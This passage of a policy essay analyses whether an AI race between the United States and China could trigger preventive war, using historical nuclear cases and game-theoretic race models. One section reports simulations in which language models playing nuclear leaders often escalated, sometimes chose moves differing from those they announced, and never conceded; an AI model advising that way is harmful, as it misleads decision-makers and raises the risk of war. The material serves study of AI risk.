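The best evidence on whether a lead grows would come from inside AI companies. They could measure how fast the same researchers, with the same number of chips, make progress using each new generation of AI. If each improvement in the AI raised the rate of progress by more than the last, *e* would be positive. CNAS wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. This would help, but a rate of progress is informative only if we also know how much computing power and how many staff produced it.

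The next year or two may also show how much followers depend on copying. If the United States closed the main routes for smuggled chips and distillation, and Chinese models then fell steadily further behind, it would show that copying had kept the lead small. If they stayed four to eight months behind, it would show that Chinese companies could keep up largely on their own. Analysts would need to measure the gap in ability as well as in months, because the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

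Governments cannot fully test whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but they can run partial tests. A navy can use its best AI to hunt its own submarines, and engineers can try to break into their own command networks or fire interceptors at realistic decoys. A successful attack would be a clear warning, but a failed one would show only that this generation of AI had failed, so a government would have to repeat the test with every new generation. It would also have to learn how long its forces took to repair a weakness, since a fix that took five years to build would be little use if AI could develop an attack in five months.

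## Whether the trailing state would go to war to stop the leader

A government that expected its rival's lead to become decisive would have to act while it still could. Whether it would go to war depends on how a war compares with the position the leader would leave it in once the lead was decisive.

### Why rivals may fail to strike a bargain

The bargaining logic that Goldstein applies to people and AI also applies to rival states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational governments may fail to agree on a settlement that both prefer to war. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and can gain by misrepresenting them. They may also face a commitment problem, meaning that they cannot credibly promise to keep the settlement. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that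 both problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

A small example shows how the commitment problem can cause a war. Let everything the two states are competing for, now and in the future, be worth 1. The trailing state gives the future a weight of *d* and the present a weight of 1 − *d*. If it fights now, it wins with probability *p* and pays a cost *c*, so war is worth *p* − *c*. If it waits, it expects the leader to take everything later. The leader can offer it everything today, but that is worth only 1 − *d*. The trailing state therefore fights if

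*p* − *c* > 1 − *d*

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, *d* is 0.9, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. As in Goldstein's example, war is then worth 0.4 to each side, so a lasting split could satisfy both. But the leader can hand over only today's share, worth 0.1. The trailing state would get the rest only if the leader kept sharing after it no longer needed to.

| Cost of war | Share the trailing state expects to keep later | Value of war | Highest value of waiting | Choice |
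|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.4 | 0.1 | Fight |
| 0.45 | None | 0.05 | 0.1 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.46 | Wait |
| 2 | None | −1.5 | 0.1 | Wait |

A higher cost of war can deter the trailing state from attacking, and so can better prospects under peace. In this example, even at the lowest cost of war, the trailing state would accept peace if it could count on keeping at least a third of what was at stake. A shift in power is therefore most dangerous when it is large, likely to happen and long-lasting.

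Concessions can make the problem worse if they weaken the state that makes them. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borderlands to Germany under the Munich agreement, and six months later it could not resist when Germany occupied Prague. A state that accepted a permanent limit on its computing power might likewise be weaker in the next negotiation.

### What nuclear weapons change

A nuclear war could do a state more harm than losing everything it was competing for, as in the last row of the table. War would then leave the state worse off even if it were certain to win. Nuclear weapons also restrain the leader, so a trailing state that can still retaliate can expect to keep its independence. As long as both arsenals are secure, the trailing state has a strong reason to avoid war and a tolerable future if it does.

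If AI made the trailing state's arsenal vulnerable, that future would no longer be possible. All-out war would still be ruinous because the leader's weapons would still work, so a cautious government might prefer to submit. But steps that carried only some risk of nuclear war would become more attractive.

Suppose a strike on the leader's data centres has a 60 percent chance of restoring the balance. If everything at stake is worth 1, the trailing state would have 0.5 if the strike succeeded and nothing if it failed, and a nuclear war would be a loss of 3. The strike is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 3*r*, where *r* is the chance that it leads to nuclear war. If the leader will soon take everything, waiting is worth at most 0.1, so the trailing state gains by striking if *r* is below about 7 percent. If its arsenal were secure and it expected to keep 40 percent, waiting could be worth 0.46, and it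 should not strike even if there were no risk of nuclear war.

The trailing state would know in advance that it could not rely on the leader's generosity once its deterrent was gone. The most dangerous time may therefore come before AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, when the trailing state expects AI to gain that ability soon.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, the leader might be more likely than the trailing state to start a war.

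The same arithmetic gives one possible reason. A state with the only AGI might have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, at a cost of 0.3, so war is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If it expects to have half of everything once its rival catches up, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It therefore attacks, even though it would have been safe if it had waited. It would also know from experience how valuable AGI was, which a state without AGI would have to guess.

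In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the report that RAND later published. According to the report, the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Slow adoption of AI would reduce the danger, because a state that was behind would expect to have time to catch up. Leaders might, in the report's words, "roll the iron dice" and attack if they expected to end up at the mercy of an enemy bent on destroying them and thought they could prevent this without a general war.

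Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AGI will be overwhelmingly powerful, they may make an attack more likely. But leaders unaware of the danger have no reason to prepare for it or to negotiate. Like Mazarr, the report proposes dispersing and hardening data centres to make an attack less useful.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. The first is that superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This skepticism probably does less to prevent war than it used to. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Still, a leader can think AI extremely important without believing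 that a rival's lead would be permanent.

An attack might also fail to destroy the leader's AI programme. But if the trailing state were only six months behind, delaying the leader by six months would restore the balance for a while. The trailing state would then have to survive retaliation, since the leader could attack its data centres too.

Finally, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looked harmless. A data centre full of AI researchers does not obviously threaten anyone, so a government would struggle to explain to its people why it was risking their lives to destroy it.

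These reasons would be much weaker during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a state that could clearly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war rather than let the rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the trailing sides regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Because the players risked no real losses, the game is better evidence that people understand the motive for war than that a government would act on it.

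The trailing state could also be the United States, where preventive war over AI is no longer discussed only by theorists. A report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, an American think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider military strikes, including preventive ones, on the data centres involved.

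### How earlier leaders weighed the choice

#### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. This resembles the situation that worries RAND's researchers most, in which the leading state can attack to preserve its monopoly. Some people wanted the United States to take advantage of its monopoly, and Bertrand Russell argued that it should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy.

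The Truman administration had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The United States had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, probably too few to defeat a country that large. The Red Army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. The United States also seemed to have more time than it did. In 1948 American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

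After that test, officials considered the question again in NSC-68, a review of American strategy completed in April 1950. They rejected a surprise attack partly because it probably would not make Moscow surrender, and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In September 1950, Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

When the Soviet Union trailed the United States in atomic weapons, its bombers could not have destroyed the American programme. Stalin instead hurried to build a bomb, with help from spies in the American project. A state that is behind in AI could also try to catch up rather than attack. Catching up would be more attractive if stolen models could close much of the gap, and less attractive if the leader needed only months to make its position permanent.

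#### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

Before China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, the Johnson administration considered attacking the country's nuclear programme. A State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only delay it. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike.

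The Soviet Union came closer to acting. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea because it did not want the Soviet Union to crush China.

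Moscow had an enormous advantage in nuclear weapons, but it could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb. An attack could also have led to a long war with a country of about 800 million people and driven China closer to the United States. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to resume talks about the border. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow intended to attack or was trying to frighten China into negotiating.

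This case suggests that a small arsenal can deter. But it offers limited reassurance about AI, because the Soviet Union could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. Even a much larger arsenal would not have let China dictate to the Soviet Union.

#### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and make up for a large American lead in long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought the new missiles made little difference to the military balance. President Kennedy worried that letting them stay would make the United States look weak and encourage further challenges, especially over Berlin.

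Kennedy's military chiefs favoured an air strike followed by an invasion, but told him the strike would probably destroy only about 90 percent of the missiles they knew about. The remaining missiles might still have been able to hit American cities. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which stopped further weapons deliveries and gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Even so, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

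Khrushchev knew that the Soviet Union would suffer terribly in a nuclear war and that the United States had many more weapons. He was also losing control of events. On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba, without permission from Moscow, ordered his forces to shoot down an American spy plane. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

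Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war over AI. The comparison is persuasive in one respect, since Kennedy accepted a high risk of war over a shift in power much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage. But the crisis also shows how two governments can overcome a commitment problem. If the United States had later prepared to invade Cuba, the Soviet Union could have threatened the United States again, in Berlin or elsewhere. A state could not enforce an agreement this way if a rival had used AI to neutralize its deterrent.

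#### A trailing state that did attack

In 1941 Japan faced a choice closer to the trailing state's. The United States had a much larger economy and had begun a huge expansion of its navy, and that summer it cut off Japan's oil. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the Japanese navy's general staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil reserves would last two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse if they waited, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

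Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, and neither did Israel when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The governments in the nuclear cases held back mainly because an attack might miss some weapons, and those left could do terrible harm. They also expected to remain secure if they did nothing. An AI race could remove that expectation, and no government has had to choose between nuclear war and permanent subjection. Four cases are also too few to estimate how a government would choose.

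### Taiwan

A war over AI might begin as a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long left unclear whether it would fight to defend it. China's leaders already have other reasons to want control of the island, so they could start the kind of crisis that Rendall and colleagues fear without believing in superintelligence.

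A blockade of Taiwan would also slow American AI without an attack on American territory, because the United States depends on factories there for most of its best chips. But it would not quickly erase the American lead. Existing data centres would keep working, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software might need few new chips. China would gain more over several years, as its own factories kept making chips while Taiwan's stood idle. Capturing Taiwan's factories would help China much less, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep running.

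Timing could also give China a motive for preventive war. As the United States builds more chip factories at home, China will be less able to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan. If Beijing also expected AI to make the American armed forces much stronger, it might conclude that its best chance to take Taiwan was passing. Washington might fight harder for Taiwan while it could not yet replace the island's factories.

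Taiwan is a more likely cause of war than a strike on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Soldiers and citizens on both sides already understand Taiwan as a reason to fight, and a blockade is easier to start gradually than a bombing campaign. A conflict over Taiwan could then provide cover for attacks on AI projects.

### Attacks on data centres

Iran attacked commercial data centres in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply.

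Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the outages affected banking and payments.

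The strikes show that a country with almost no AI industry can put large data centres out of action. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a preventive war. Iran was already fighting the United States, and it was not trying to stop an AI project from reaching superintelligence. It also hit sites in two small countries without nuclear weapons.

China may see an American data centre in the Gulf as an American asset, but an attack on it would be less likely to bring a nuclear response than an attack on the United States itself. If companies moved their most important AI work abroad, a trailing state would have more targets it dared to hit. Keeping that work at home would make an attack riskier for both sides, but it would not make the data centres physically harder to destroy.

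### AI advisers in a crisis

The leaders in these cases took advice from people, but future leaders may rely partly on AI, which could read more intelligence than any staff and be less prone to panic. Rendall and colleagues accept that this might make decisions more rational, but they warn that AI could miss things that people grasp intuitively and that an adversary could manipulate it. They cite an argument by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

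In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) later had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games that simulated a crisis. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

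The models often used nuclear threats, which rarely made an opponent back down. At least one side made a nuclear signal, such as an alert or a demonstration, in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Opponent de-escalated after a nuclear-level move | 25% of 268 cases |
| Opponent de-escalated after the use of tactical nuclear weapons or worse | 18% |
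| Games in which Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% |
| The same for Gemini | 79% |
| The same for GPT-5.2 | 64% |
| Full-scale nuclear wars that a model chose deliberately | 1, by Gemini |
| Full-scale nuclear wars after an accident | 2, both by GPT-5.2 |

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, its restraint over 18 turns led Gemini to expect a conventional attack, but it chose a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out. The simulation's accident rule turned that campaign into full-scale war. A state that expected its rival's AI to become unstoppable within months would also face a deadline, so a model that seemed cautious in tests without one might give that state very different advice.

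Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power. Models argued that they should act before their position got worse or an opportunity passed. But the instructions for the rising power stated that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this evidence. Payne acknowledges a similar problem with deadlines. They appeared only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have affected the results.

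Other limits also count against treating these games as forecasts. The instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk, the models faced no real consequences, and all three models now have successors. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models older than those he used were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

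The most worrying result is that no model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the available moves gave something up, ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most conciliatory move the models chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of their choices. Khrushchev and Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis by each giving up missiles. An adviser that never recommended a concession would make a settlement like theirs harder to reach, particularly if both governments were using similar models.

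## When it pays a state to race and when it pays to stop

A trailing state has to choose between war and submission only if the leader keeps racing. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to work out when a state gains by racing towards superintelligence and when it does better by stopping. Their models are much simpler than real governments, but they show which beliefs lead a state to race and which lead it to stop.

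### How rivalry wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the earliest of these models. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

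Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is also worth 0 to a sworn enemy, but it is worth something to a less hostile team. Each team cuts its precautions as long as the better chance of winning is worth the extra danger. Its rivals do the same, until they all reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can gain by changing only its own precautions.

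The table shows the chance of disaster at that point, assuming the range of abilities is twice the score a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sworn enemies | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams half as hostile | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five sworn enemies | 60% | 67% | 67% |

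Hostility and extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and in these examples so does knowing a rival's ability. Suppose two sworn enemies know that one of them is 0.3 ahead in ability. The leader cuts its safety to 0.3, because at that level even a rival that took no precautions could not overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would set its precautions by its own ability, and would take large risks only if it was weak.

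In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state with a slightly better project is only somewhat more likely to finish first. The paper finds that learning about a rival can then make the race safer. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, though states that discover they are close may cut corners. In the example plotted in the paper, states are safer knowing each other's abilities than knowing only their own, unless luck matters so little that a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. In that case, sharing the knowledge adds to the danger.

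Ignorance made the missile race of the 1950s worse, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. Better information can also intensify a race. The Sputnik launch in 1957 showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

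Published estimates of a four-to-eight-month lead give the American and Chinese governments a reason to cut corners if they think a lead of that size could decide the race. Otherwise, the estimates may do no harm.

### What a state can expect from racing or pausing

For sworn enemies in the 2013 model, human extinction is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be far worse, and find that stopping can then be in a state's own interest. Their model has four variables:

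- The gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 if the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything. At 0.7 a state that loses a safe race still gets 30 percent of what victory is worth.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is the harm each state suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1.
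- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck can outweigh ability.

Each state can race, or it can pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control, while one that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. No survey measured this risk directly. The figure is a judgement Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale.

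If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses does as well as if it had 0.15 more ability. Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the state's chance of keeping control of its AI if it wins, and *r* is its rival's chance. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

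If two states are equal, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that races alone has an 82 percent chance of winning. Its payoffs depend on *C* as follows.

| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither state has much reason to trust the other's promise to pause, because each would gain by breaking its own. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption".

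When *C* is 3, a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust game or *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman also think the race to superintelligence is a trust problem. When *C* is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Safe Harmony".

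For two equal states, mutual pausing becomes stable once *C* passes

(1/0.15) × (1 − exp(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

Mutual racing stops being stable only once *C* passes

(0.85/0.15) × (exp(1.5) − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

The 1.5 in these formulas is 0.15 divided by σ, and the 0.5 is each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

Defeat is worth 0 when *W* is 1, so a government's *C* reaches 1.6 if it thinks the gap between defeat and losing control is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Someone who expects to survive defeat, and expects everyone to die if AI escapes control, would probably put *C* higher than that. A government would need a much stronger conviction to put *C* above 8.9 and pause while an equal rival races ahead.

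When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on how much the two governments trust each other. They need less trust if both think a loss of control would be worse. On these payoffs, when *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause too. That threshold falls to 48 percent when *C* is 3 and 13 percent when *C* is 6.

### Unequal rivals and smaller prizes

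The thresholds move a long way when the other variables change.

| Conditions | Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is above | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Gap of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Gap of 0.2, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

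A state has less to fear from pausing if it would still get 30 percent of the prize after losing. The leader could promise to share, but that promise would face the commitment problem. Greater uncertainty also favours pausing, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If *C* is 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If the leader raced too, its chance of winning would rise from 62 to 88 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would rise to 15 percent, so at this value of *C* the leader prefers to pause.

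This result goes against the common argument that a leader must race because its rival will. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a leader who pauses loses 0.15 of its lead, however long the pause lasts. A leader that stopped for several years while its rival carried on could lose its whole lead.

The laggard can also be willing to pause if defeat is less harmful. With *W* at 0.7 and *C* still at 3, both states pause. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds something similar in another model of risky technology races. If rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

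When *W* is 1 and *C* is above 3.6, the unequal states can pause without trusting each other. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Two equal states still need some trust until *C* reaches 8.9. ISS African Futures argues that parity would make the world safer, but in this model that is true only if governments' fear of losing control is moderate. If *C* is between 1.6 and 3.6, equal states can sustain a pause that these unequal states cannot. Above 3.6, a clear gap makes the pause more reliable.

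In this model, two states that pause eventually finish the race safely and one of them wins, unlike in permanent coexistence or the long halt in MIRI's draft treaty. When *W* is 1, equal states that pause each accept an even chance of ending up at the other's mercy, and a state that trails by 0.2 accepts an 88 percent chance. The trailing state might prefer sabotage or war, which the model does not include.

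The 15 percent figure is also important because it sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. If racing were just as fast but carried only a 5 percent risk, then for equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, *C* would have to exceed about 6.8, instead of 1.6, before mutual pausing was stable. A government that thinks its engineers can hurry safely therefore has much more reason to race.

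### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the choice more simply. Being first to AGI is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A state that holds back while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of being first, which is less than a half. If either state accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

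(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a state gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If *c* is larger than this gain, the states are in a trust game.

The two models put the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game in almost the same place. If *x* is 0.18, as for equal states in the example from Roussel and colleagues, and *A* − *B* is 1, a state gains 0.32 by accelerating alone. In that example, it also has about a 12 percent chance of winning and then losing control. When *C* is 1.6, losing control turns a payoff of 1 into −1.6, so the expected loss is about 0.32, which offsets the gain.

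The two models differ on what a state should do once its rival is racing. In RAND's model, the danger is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. A state that holds back therefore loses ground without reducing the danger, so mutual racing is stable however great it is. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger comes only from the winner's AI. In their model, a careful state still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins, so a state that fears losing control enough will pause even if its rival doesn't.

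*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, replies to the claim that a treaty makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over 50 percent. Suppose that, compared with nobody building superintelligence, doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good. Once the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + *k*), the race becomes a trust game, in which each state does better to stop if its rivals stop too. If doom is nine times as bad, that threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

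If the chance of doom is 15 percent, *k* has to be at least 5.7, which is a *C* of about 2.3 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use. This is higher than 1.6 because the post assumes that a state racing alone is certain to win. In the post's model, how bad defeat would be does not affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how confident a state must be in its rival before it stops. Aschenbrenner's worry about being left permanently behind therefore matters even in a trust game.

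### Choosing more than once

All these calculations treat the race as a single decision, but real governments can change course. Abraham and colleagues also consider states that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If one state accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on.

Suppose a state would gain 0.3 by accelerating alone and the shared loss is 0.2, which makes a single race a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI arrives, a state also gains 0.10 if both hold back, 0.05 if both accelerate, and 0.15 if it alone accelerates. Restraint then holds if AGI has a 10 or 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, but fails at 90 percent, because a state that cheats is likely to win before its rival can punish it.

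Abraham and colleagues assume this chance is constant, but governments would probably see it rise. An agreement might therefore hold for years and fail just before AGI arrived. It would also be harder to sustain if states gained more from racing together than from holding back together, as they might while customers will pay for ever more capable models. However, Root (2026) notes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

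A state also needs less trust in its rival if it can respond when the rival races. In the example with equal states and *C* at 3, a state that pauses while its rival races is 0.16 worse off than if it raced too. If inspectors caught the rival early enough to halve this loss, the state would need to be only 32 percent confident that its rival would pause, rather than 48 percent.

But inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused might also discover that it is close behind, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes a leader cut corners. Ideally, inspections would show whether a state was keeping the agreement without revealing much about how capable its AI was. Plan A's rule that companies publish their training methods would reveal both.

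### Divided states and different fears

In the models, each state is a single player with one set of interests, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there are smaller contests inside every country. An American president serves a four-year term and may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. Companies also race each other. If five hostile American companies behaved like the five teams in the 2013 model, they would create a great deal of danger even without China.

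Leaders may also want different things from the people they govern. A commenter on the forum post points out that a leader who builds superintelligence quickly could live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought this way might take a risk that most citizens would refuse.

Another simplification is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's project adds to the danger. If the two states are very hostile, contribute equally to the danger and do not know their own abilities, the level of safety they choose can fall by 45 percent, because each state's precautions protect it from only part of the danger. The effect may differ when a state is deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. According to the post, mutual pausing could become the only stable outcome if even a losing project could kill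 everyone.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments assess the danger in the same way. If they don't, a race can start even if only one of them doubts the danger. Suppose the United States and China are equally matched, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, but the United States puts *C* at 3 and China puts it at 1. China races whatever the United States does, so the United States races too. If the United States led by 0.2, it would be willing to join a mutual pause even if it thought losing control was no worse than defeat, so the pause would depend on China's view of the danger.

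Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes that several governments have founded, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that governments worry about AI, but not how they would weigh losing control against losing to a rival. More capable AI can also make victory look more valuable, which would offset some of the added fear.

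### Keeping options open

A government that does not know how dangerous superintelligence is, or how much winning is worth, may want to put off choosing between racing and stopping. RAND gives the United States this advice in a 2026 strategy paper, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The strategy, which RAND calls "Freedom of Action", aims to preserve America's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage while making sure that humanity survives and keeps control of its future.

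The paper describes seven strategies the United States might eventually need.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other programmes |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing computing power and governance |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, outside testing and gradual release |
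| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced development and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of Society | Build self-sustaining settlements that could survive AI-enabled attacks |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to make AI safe |

RAND groups Dominance, Co-Development and Preparedness under "coexistence", meaning coexistence between people and advanced AI. Dominance could still leave little room for coexistence between the United States and China.

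The best strategy depends on five things nobody yet knows: how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to restrain it, whether one of them can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home and abroad. If danger is close, RAND favours strategies that buy time. If a decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone may make sense. Similarly, in the race models, a high *C* favours pausing and a high *W* favours racing.

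In the meantime, RAND wants the United States to invest in AI safety, track AI development and computing power at home and abroad, build tools for verifying agreements, modernise its national security agencies and write emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Frelinger and Mueller also want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, but put more emphasis on avoiding a strategic disaster along the way.

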